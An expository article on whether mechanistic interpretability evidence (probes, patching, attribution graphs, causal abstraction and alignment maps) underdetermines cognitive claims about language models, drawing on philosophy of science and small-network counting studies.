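# Do mechanistic interpretability results underdetermine claims about model cognition?

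## Circuit evidence, cognitive claims and underdetermination

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the inside of neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Much of the current work concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The procedures these models use to answer a question or finish a sentence arise during training and are not programmed by developers, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, hypothesizing what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

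Mechanistic interpretability results are often described in psychological terms. A model is said to "plan" a line of verse, "reason" through two steps or "know" that a statement is false. These cognitive framings go beyond the measurements, so two people can accept every measurement in a paper and still disagree about its framing. Philosophers of science speak of underdetermination when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible accounts and does not decide between them. The extent of this problem in interpretability depends on what researchers measure.

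### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer makes two additions. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. A head computes a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic. Write h₀ for the starting vector, and a₁ and m₁ for what attention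 and the MLP add at layer 1. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the stream after n layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. For the prompt "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets a high score.

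Each component's contribution is a separate term in the residual stream's sum, so an experimenter can remove or replace one term and observe how this affects the later layers.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a model's internal activity that tend to be active for one recognisable concept. A direction that is active on "Houston", "Dallas" and "the Lone Star State" would be a Texas feature. The label is a person's interpretation of the cases in which the feature is active. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction matching a concept may be only one of several structures that represent it.

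A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that this subset should ideally be minimal. For example, two attention heads can together make a model write "Lovelace" after "Ada" because the full name appeared earlier in the text.

Researchers look for features and circuits with several tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. For example, it might use activity in the middle layers to tell whether a film review is favourable. The other tools change the activity. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. An experimenter might zero one attention head and check whether the model still closes its brackets. Activation patching replaces part of the internal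 state with the corresponding part from another input. An experimenter might run "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert a layer's activity from "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the model outputs "Rome" instead of "Paris". Steering adds a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the activity to push the output one way. For example, adding a refusal direction can make a model decline a harmless request.

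These tools yield different kinds of evidence, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) classify in *Position* using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Probes provide evidence of association. A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but the network may not use it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that how well a probe extracts a property does not correlate with how much the model's task depends on that property. Ablation, patching and steering are interventions, and they support claims about how a particular change affected the output on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim concerns a single run and states that the output would have been different if a feature had been absent. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone does not establish such a claim, which also requires a model of how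 everything else in the run would have responded.

### How an attribution graph is built

Several disputed claims about language models rest on attribution graphs. Each graph is computed for one prompt and shows how features promote one another and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the version most relevant here in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both imitation errors and feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained transcoders with up to 30 million features.

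Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To make the two models agree exactly on a single prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original's run and add an error term for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. This ensures that both models give the same output on that prompt, but it does not guarantee that they reach it by the same mechanism.

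With those quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activity of its source multiplied by a connection weight, so a source with activity 4 and weight 0.5 adds 2 to its target. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they perturb features in the original model and compare the changes with what the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that the changes generally match the predictions in kind, though not necessarily in exact size, with some deviations.

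In one of their examples, the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, continuing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's initial in its position in the acronym, and the paths meet in features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts by changing the attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed.

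### From measurements to a cognitive word

Getting from data of this sort to a claim such as "the model reasons in two steps" takes three inferences: from measurements to a circuit, from the circuit to an algorithm, and from the algorithm to a description in cognitive terms. At each stage, more than one conclusion can fit the evidence.

Joshi and colleagues point out that when ablation shows that a set of components matters to a behaviour, it does not show that the set is unique. A network can contain redundant pathways, so another set might have passed the same test, and which set a search returns can depend on its starting point and settings. Two different circuits do not necessarily conflict, though. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that biologists describe one organism as organs, cells and molecules without contradiction,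 and they doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. Transcoders and similar tools may yield one broad feature or five narrow ones depending on the experimenter's settings, and both descriptions can be correct. Underdetermination arises only where the accounts conflict, for example over whether the behaviour will survive a given ablation.

To infer an algorithm from a circuit, researchers have to work out what the parts compute together. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished this question from what the physical parts are. As *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) summarizes his distinction, the algorithmic level concerns processes and representations, and the implementation level concerns how these take physical form. A circuit diagram with labelled nodes does not fit neatly into either level, since its wiring comes from measurement and its labels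 from interpretation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists as an open problem that one circuit can have several interpretations. Plausibility is a poor guide for choosing among them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a method based on Fourier transforms instead of the ordinary sums with carries that people would expect. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

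Researchers who agree on the algorithm a model uses can still disagree about which cognitive term describes it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its attribution graph has a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as "two-step symbolic reasoning". Someone else could accept the whole path and call it two associations in a row. "Lying" is a harder case because, on the usual philosophical definition, a liar asserts something that he or she does not believe, so a lie detector for language models presupposes that the models have beliefs. Probes can often read from a model's activity whether a statement is true, and Azaria and Mitchell presented such a result in 2023 as extracting the model's "internal belief". As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein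 and Daniel Herrmann replied that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to drive appropriate behaviour. That objection led to new experiments, but experiments may be unable to settle other disputes about words, because the parties expect the same results and differ over what the word requires.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways evidence can fail to support a claim. In the first, called non-identifiability, several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. In the second, the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. Reporting a successful probe as proof that a network computes a concept is the second kind of failure, and more data of the same type will not fix it.

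Joshi and colleagues studied how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to place the method and wording of each claim on Pearl's ladder. Of the 185 claims that received a score, 53.5% had wording at least one rung above the method; typically, a paper described a patching result using "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure is uncertain because other language models that repeated the grading agreed only moderately about the wording, and the share falls to 47% if conventional phrases are not counted. A loosely worded result may also be sound, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as a measure of unreliable findings.

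### Holist, contrastive and transient underdetermination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The article then distinguishes several problems called underdetermination.

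The idea of holist underdetermination goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to find Neptune in 1846. They also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and the orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

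Suppose an interpretability researcher suppresses a model's Texas feature, and the model still answers "Austin". The model may not use Texas as an intermediate step. But the feature may also have been mislabelled, the suppression may have been too weak, or another pathway may have made up for the loss.

Contrastive underdetermination occurs when more than one theory fits the same evidence. In its strongest form, which philosophers associate with W. V. O. Quine and Bas van Fraassen, rival theories fit all possible evidence. In van Fraassen's example, Newton's universe could be at rest or moving as a whole at a constant velocity, and every observation made inside it would be the same either way. Philosophers disagree about how many real theories have rivals of this kind. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem on a small scale. If an experiment shows only that a certain plane in a model's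 activation space matters, researchers can draw the plane's axes in any orientation. One researcher could label the axes "honesty" and "politeness", another could rotate them and choose different labels, and the experiment would support both choices equally.

Transient underdetermination, a term from the philosopher Larry Sklar, is a milder variety of the contrastive kind. The rival explanations make different predictions but fit the evidence so far equally well, or nearly so. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, when a probe result is compatible both with a model using some information and with the model merely carrying it, researchers need to intervene on that information to tell which is true. Even after new evidence settles one such tie, another may remain, because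 there may be a better account that nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this has usually been the case in the history of science. In his examples, the evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, and later for Descartes's, also supported successors that nobody had yet conceived.

### What one result does, and what several do together

Between deciding a question and leaving it untouched there are many degrees, and the likelihood ratio measures them. Let E be a result and let H1 and H2 be rival hypotheses. P(E|H1) is the probability of obtaining E if H1 is true, and P(E|H2) is its probability if H2 is true. According to the Law of Likelihood, which *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) attributes to the philosopher Ian Hacking, E supports H1 over H2 whenever the ratio

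P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)

is greater than 1. The size of the ratio gives the strength of the support, and nothing else about the two probabilities matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains. A result with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 is worth exactly as much as one with 0.03 and 0.02.

Two hypotheses could explain why a model completes "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the" with "yen". Under H1, the model first retrieves Japan, then uses it to get to the yen. Under H2, the model goes directly from Kyoto to the yen, and the activity corresponding to Japan is a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. The numbers below are invented.

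| Result | Probability if H1 | Probability if H2 | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads "Japan" from the activity at "Kyoto" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ablating the Japan features makes "yen" less likely | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 3 |
| Patching in the Mexico features makes "peso" more likely | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2 | 6 |
| Towns that the model places in the wrong country get that country's currency | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 15 |
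| The model is right about small towns that texts seldom mention alongside money | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 45 |

No single experiment has a ratio above 3, and a critic could fairly say that H2 survives each one. Together, the five favour H1 by 45 to 1. A reader who began with even odds should now put H1 at about 98%, and one who began at 20 to 1 against it should put it at about 69%, so reasonable people can see the same evidence and still differ in how confident they are. A result can also count against H1. If the ablation had failed to make "yen" less likely, its ratio would have been 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the combined ratio would have been 7.5.

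Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the results are independent given each hypothesis, and Duhem's auxiliary assumptions make them dependent. Suppose there is an even chance that the researchers found the right features. If they did, suppose the ablation result has probability 1 under H1 and 0.2 under H2, a ratio of 5. If they did not, they have damaged some other part of the network, and "yen" becomes less likely with probability 0.6 under either hypothesis. Averaging the two cases gives the 0.8 and 0.4 in the table, so doubt about the features has reduced the ratio from 5 to 2. For the patching result, suppose the probabilities are 0.9 under H1 and 0.2 under H2 with the right features, and 0.5 under either hypothesis with the wrong ones. Both experiments depend on the same features, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The probability that both succeed is then 0.60 under H1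 and 0.17 under H2. Their joint ratio is about 3.5, compared with 4 if the results were independent, and the total drops from 45 to about 40.

In practice, researchers have to judge these probabilities for themselves, and a critic may judge them differently. Strict likelihoodists apply the law of likelihood only to hypotheses that fix exact probabilities for the data, and "the model first retrieves the country" does not fix how often a probe will succeed. Hacking himself came to doubt that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in different applications. The arithmetic still helps locate a disagreement, because each side must state how surprising a result would be if the other side were right.

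Suppose an account H3 gives every result in the table the same probability as H1 does. Its defenders might accept the whole mechanism and deny only that it should be called "reasoning". Each likelihood ratio between H1 and H3 is then 1, and so is their product, however many results are included. Many results that each slightly favor one account can together provide strong evidence, but more results of this kind can't distinguish H1 from H3. To resolve the disagreement, someone would have to find an experiment for which the two accounts make different predictions, or settle what "reasoning" means.

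## Formal results: when causal evidence fits more than one algorithm

Causal abstraction is the mathematical theory behind inferring an algorithm from a circuit. It defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm and gives researchers a way to test this with interventions. They first propose an algorithm and then search the network for its variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where" and also counts the explanations that fit small XOR networks. Attribution graphs reverse the order, because training fixes the features before anyone proposes an algorithm.

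*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents causal abstraction analysis as a way to determine how a network "does, in fact, achieve its behavior". A 2025 theorem shows that it can do so only if researchers restrict how they match the algorithm to the network. Without a restriction, nearly every algorithm that gives the right answers passes the analysis.

### Causal abstraction, step by step

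Psychologists use a task in which the subject sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects within each pair are identical in both pairs or different in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. For example, the answer is "no" if one pair is two apples and the other is a pear and a plum.

The analysis starts with a candidate algorithm, which here has two intermediate variables, B1 and B2. B1 is 1 if the objects in the first pair are the same and 0 if they differ. B2 is defined the same way for the second pair. The algorithm outputs "yes" when B1 = B2.

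Researchers next map network states to the variables. In the simplest case, each variable has its own group of neurons. But trained networks usually spread a variable over neurons that also carry other information, so researchers first pass a layer's activity through an invertible function, the alignment map φ, and assign the variables to separate coordinates of the result. This assignment matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matched intervention need not show where each variable is represented.

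The matched interventions use two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, the researcher runs the base input but sets B1 to the value it has on the source input. In the network, the researcher runs both inputs, applies φ to both states, replaces the base's B1 coordinates with the source's, applies the inverse of φ, and lets the later layers finish the computation. This is called an interchange intervention, and it is activation patching in the coordinates defined by φ.

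Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these swaps after which the two outputs agree. For n swaps, with base inputs bᵢ and source inputs sᵢ,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ [ N(bᵢ, Z ← sᵢ) = A(bᵢ, Z ← sᵢ) ]

where N is the network's output, A is the algorithm's output, Z is the variable whose value comes from the source, and each bracket counts as 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it does not. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each match as a piece of evidence for the algorithm.

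Researchers seldom know φ in advance. Distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), keeps the network frozen and trains φ by gradient descent to make the outputs agree. Researchers then measure IIA on new swaps, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. The original method allows only linear maps, in effect rotations of the activation space.

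### A two-variable example

Suppose a network stores the two variables in two neurons, with n1 = B1 + B2 and n2 = B1 − B2, and its later layers answer "yes" when n2 is 0. The base input is two apples with a pear and a plum, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and (n1, n2) = (1, 1). The source input is a fig and a lime with two kiwis, so B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and (n1, n2) = (1, −1). The right answer to both is "no". But if B1 takes its value from the source while B2 keeps its base value, both variables are 0 and the algorithm answers "yes".

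Copying either neuron from the source does not reproduce this. Copying n1 leaves the state at (1, 1), and copying n2 changes it to (1, −1), so the network answers "no" in both cases. The map u = (n1 + n2)/2 and v = (n1 − n2)/2 recovers B1 and B2. Under this map, the base becomes (1, 0) and the source becomes (0, 1). Copying u from the source gives (0, 0), which converts back to n1 = 0 and n2 = 0, and the network answers "yes".

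Each input has one of four combinations of B1 and B2, so there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source to check.

| Coordinate copied to change B1 | Matching outputs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| n2 | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| u | 16 of 16 | 100% |

The method has worked as it should so far, but it runs into trouble with a different network, adapted from an example in Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). The network's early layers compute the final answer in one step from all four objects and store it in a neuron, d2, as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Another neuron, d1, stores B1, but no other part of the network uses it. The later layers output "yes" if d2 is above one half.

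Copying d1 from another input never changes this network's answer, so without a map its IIA for B1 is 50%. But a researcher can choose a map where u = d1 and v is 1 when d1 equals d2 and 0 otherwise, so that v always equals B2. The inverse map then sets d2 to 1 when u equals v and to 0 otherwise. With the same fruit as before, the base is (u, v) = (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Copying u gives (0, 0), so the inverse map sets d2 to 1 and the network answers "yes", which matches the algorithm's answer. The two answers also match for the other 15 pairs of base and source inputs.

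The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is now 100% for an algorithm that compares two stored judgements, even though the later layers don't compare them. The inverse map, which the researcher supplied, does the comparison.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen very generally. Take any network and any algorithm for the same task. If five conditions hold, some alignment map makes them agree under every interchange intervention:

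1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

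The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some models cannot output every token in their vocabulary, but earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. No two inputs share a state, so each state identifies its input and the map can work like a lookup table. The map recodes the states that ordinary inputs produce so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable, because the variable's value can be calculated from it. Swapping coordinates creates combinations that no ordinary input produces. The inverse map sends each of these combinations to an unused state that leads the network to give the same answer as the algorithm.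 There are always enough unused states, because the combinations are countable and the states leading to each answer are uncountable.

A map of this kind already encodes the correct answers, and Sutter and colleagues themselves call it extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Their experiments address whether it can be found that way.

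They trained small networks, with three layers of 16 neurons, on the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with B1 and B2 fell substantially at the third layer, which would ordinarily suggest that this layer no longer holds the variables in usable form. With a reversible neural network as a flexible non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect at all three layers. Even untrained networks with random weights reached over 80% with this map.

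The exception was an algorithm that stores the first object itself as its only intermediate variable. Its IIA stayed at around 50% under every map. The non-linear map fitted the training set with over 99% accuracy when trained on only 1,000 swaps, but did not get above 55% on the training set when trained on 1.28 million. The map probably lacked the capacity for the function that the proof describes. So in practice, a given non-linear map can match a network to many algorithms, but not to all of them.

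The language-model experiment used sentences such as "Ann and Bea found a mango. Bea gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learn the task. With random weights, the non-linear map gave 100% IIA at every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31-million and 70-million models, though less accurately. A model that cannot do the task can still get a high score because every run in the test includes a swap, and so passes through the trained map. The alignment was perfect for most, but not all, of five training seeds of the largest model.

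A 100% score from such a map is therefore about equally probable whether or not the network uses the algorithm, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Running more swaps of the same type would not help.

Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. The variables p, q and r are each true when the objects in one of three pairs are the same. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always have the same value but different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, then scored both networks against both formulas.

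| Formula the network was trained to use | IIA for that formula, linear map | IIA for the other formula, linear map | IIA for either, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| q and (p or r) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

These scores are for the second layer, where training had placed the variables. The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, but with the non-linear map the scores no longer distinguished between the algorithms.

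### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had raised a similar problem decades earlier. As the philosopher Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar. If they were right, saying that a brain runs a certain program would tell us nothing about the brain.

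Putnam's construction relies on labelling. A rock passes through a series of physical states over a few minutes, because its temperature and the positions of its atoms keep changing. If the automaton goes through states A, B and A, we can label the rock's first state A, its second B and its third A. Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the automaton.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a rock doesn't implement a computation just by passing through a series of states that can be labeled to match it. The labels describe only what the rock actually did. To implement the computation, it would have to make the right transitions from other starting states and inputs too. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computational state, with matching causal relations between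 them.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of one particular run. That would not be much use to interpretability researchers, who want to know how a model will respond when its input or internal state changes.

Geiger and colleagues describe the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it still holds under Chalmers's requirements. Causal abstraction seems to meet those requirements, since it has separate variables and each swap tests a counterfactual. But the map can label the network's responses to interventions in whatever way the algorithm requires, much as Putnam labelled the states of the rock. The theorem is weaker than Putnam's claim in another respect. It covers only systems that already solve the task and keep all the information about their inputs, which a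 rock does not do.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network matched to an algorithm by a complicated map implements that algorithm in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations, and a contrived map gives little reason to expect that.

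### Three ways to restrict the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This eliminates the false match in the fruit example, where exchanging base and source gives two swaps, one changing d1 from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. Under the algorithm, both swaps must turn a "no" into a "yes", so both must raise d2. With a linear map, the two swaps would change d2 by equal and opposite amounts, so at most one can succeed. The restriction also separated the two formulas in the test with known answers.

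The linear representation hypothesis justifies restricting the search to linear maps. It holds that networks encode information in directions or flat subspaces of their activity, where later layers can easily read it. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had shown that a causal variable has a non-linear form. They do cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. If a language model did something similar, a linear search could reject the correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasoning is circular, because a method that assumes linear encoding is poorly suited to testing whether encoding is linear. The IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps too can learn some of the task.

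Another option is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The case for this is strong because a claim about an algorithm covers cases nobody has tried yet. A child who really compares two judgements of sameness when tested on faces should also manage pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues point to work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira.

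How much this removes depends on how new the inputs are. The Pythia tests described above already used new sentences, and the random networks passed. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model but remained perfect on the trained one, where the linear map also scored reasonably well. The random model's map had therefore depended on particular names. In the test with the two formulas, non-linear maps still fit both on new random examples. The theory does not help researchers choose a test because, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, it does not specify which interventions to evaluate.

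Researchers could instead allow any map but penalize its complexity. As the fruit example illustrates, a complicated map can itself perform the computation attributed to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues add that neural networks tend to learn compressible solutions, which gives some reason to expect a compact account to predict new behaviour. This approach counts against an algorithm that needs a much more complex map than its rival to fit. Considering complexity also reveals a change in the Pythia results that the best attainable score does not show. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout the 410-million-parameter model's training, even before the model could do the task, whereas one- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training advanced.

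It is difficult to decide how heavily to penalize a complex map. If one algorithm reaches 94% with a linear map and another reaches 99% with a small non-linear one, the theory doesn't determine whether the extra five percentage points justify the extra layers. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property instead of finding it in the network. They tried comparing probes with ones trained on meaningless labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe a probe, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the matter.

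These restrictions work best together. An algorithm that fits through a linear map, on names and formats absent from the map's training, has passed tests that random networks and deliberately planted rivals can fail. Another algorithm may still pass the same tests. In the first network of the fruit example, an algorithm that stores only B1 and computes the rest in one later step fits through the same linear map as the one that stores both. Those two accounts are compatible because one is a less detailed version of the other, but no restriction on maps guarantees that all the algorithms that pass will be compatible.

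### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers should not word a result as a claim on a higher rung of Pearl's causal ladder than the rung their evidence comes from. They apply this rule to a model that refuses some harmful requests.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activity at a layer predicts refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
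| Intervention: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work on new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual: for one harmful request that the model obeyed, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change would work for other requests |

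The rule catches the common mistake of treating a sufficient component as a necessary one. If patching a component makes the model refuse, the component is sufficient to shift the output in that experiment, but it may not be necessary for refusals in ordinary runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing in both directions, by restoring a component in a damaged run and damaging it in a normal one. Joshi and colleagues regard this as a practical step towards closing the gap.

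Besides evidence from the right rung of the causal ladder, Joshi and colleagues require identifiability, meaning that the evidence must rule out other answers to the same question. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows why the second requirement is needed. Interchange interventions are causal experiments, and a perfect IIA is the strongest result they can give, yet with unrestricted maps it doesn't single out any algorithm. A claim that fits the evidence would name the class of maps and the inputs, for example "under linear maps, swapping these coordinates had the effects that the two-variable algorithm predicts on 98% of the test pairs". Saying that the model compares two judgements also assumes that linear maps are the right ones and that no conflicting algorithm would have scored as well.

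How much of this ambiguity matters depends on how the result will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that for steering it may be enough to identify the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, without separating the concepts inside it. To edit one piece of a model's knowledge without changing related pieces, a researcher has to identify the individual concepts.

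## Small networks whose explanations can be counted or proved

Sutter and colleagues proved that nearly any correct algorithm can fit a network if the alignment map is unrestricted. In a very small network, researchers can restrict the maps enough for a computer to try them all and count the explanations that fit. Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logical functions.

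### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

The main example is a network trained on XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation of the network consists of an algorithm built from logic gates (such as AND and OR) and an assignment of those gates to neurons.

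Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they enumerated the sub-networks connecting the inputs to the output, ran each one on its own, and kept those that made no errors. They then labelled the neurons layer by layer, with each label treating activity above some cut-off as 1 and activity below it as 0. They accepted a label if its values matched a logic gate applied to the labels of the previous layer. In the algorithm-first search, they started with an XOR algorithm, tried assigning its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

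They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. This definition excludes harmless differences, such as one description being more detailed than the other.

The circuit-first search found 85 sub-networks that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 in all. The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms, and both passed, with 159 perfect assignments between them. Most of these explanations are incompatible, and the criteria give no reason to prefer one to another.

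Their detailed results for a second XOR network of the same size help explain such numbers. One of its neurons is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. It detects "neither" if the cut-off is 0.321 and "not both" if the cut-off is −0.003. One small circuit containing this neuron has 24 labellings, 12 for each cut-off. A label with three values, for the number of 1s in the input, would cover both readings, so part of the count comes from allowing only two values.

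For the same network, they also tested 56 XOR algorithms. All 56 give the right outputs, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them, but interchange interventions eliminated 52. The remaining four had 12 perfect assignments between them, though some of these differ only in how the values are labelled. One of the four computes "not both, and at least one", and another computes "not (both or neither)" in the same neurons, with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two form a similar pair. Counting each pair as one algorithm leaves two algorithms and six assignments. These still differ on which of two neurons records that at least one input is 1, and on whether a neuron in the second hidden layer already holds the final answer.

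### Would the problem disappear in larger models?

Networks this small may be misleading, so Méloux and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Increasing the width alone made the problem worse. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search, excluding networks for which they found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

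However, the wider networks had more neurons without having more tasks to perform, whereas a language model has to fit many tasks into its neurons. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly from one gate to four, and they detected no significant change after that. This supports the idea that a network has fewer explanations when it is trained on more tasks. But all six gates take the same two inputs, so the experiment gives little indication of how far the number would fall in a language model.

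Changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of error-free circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but increased the number of labellings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The noise made no significant difference to the algorithm-first search. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed.

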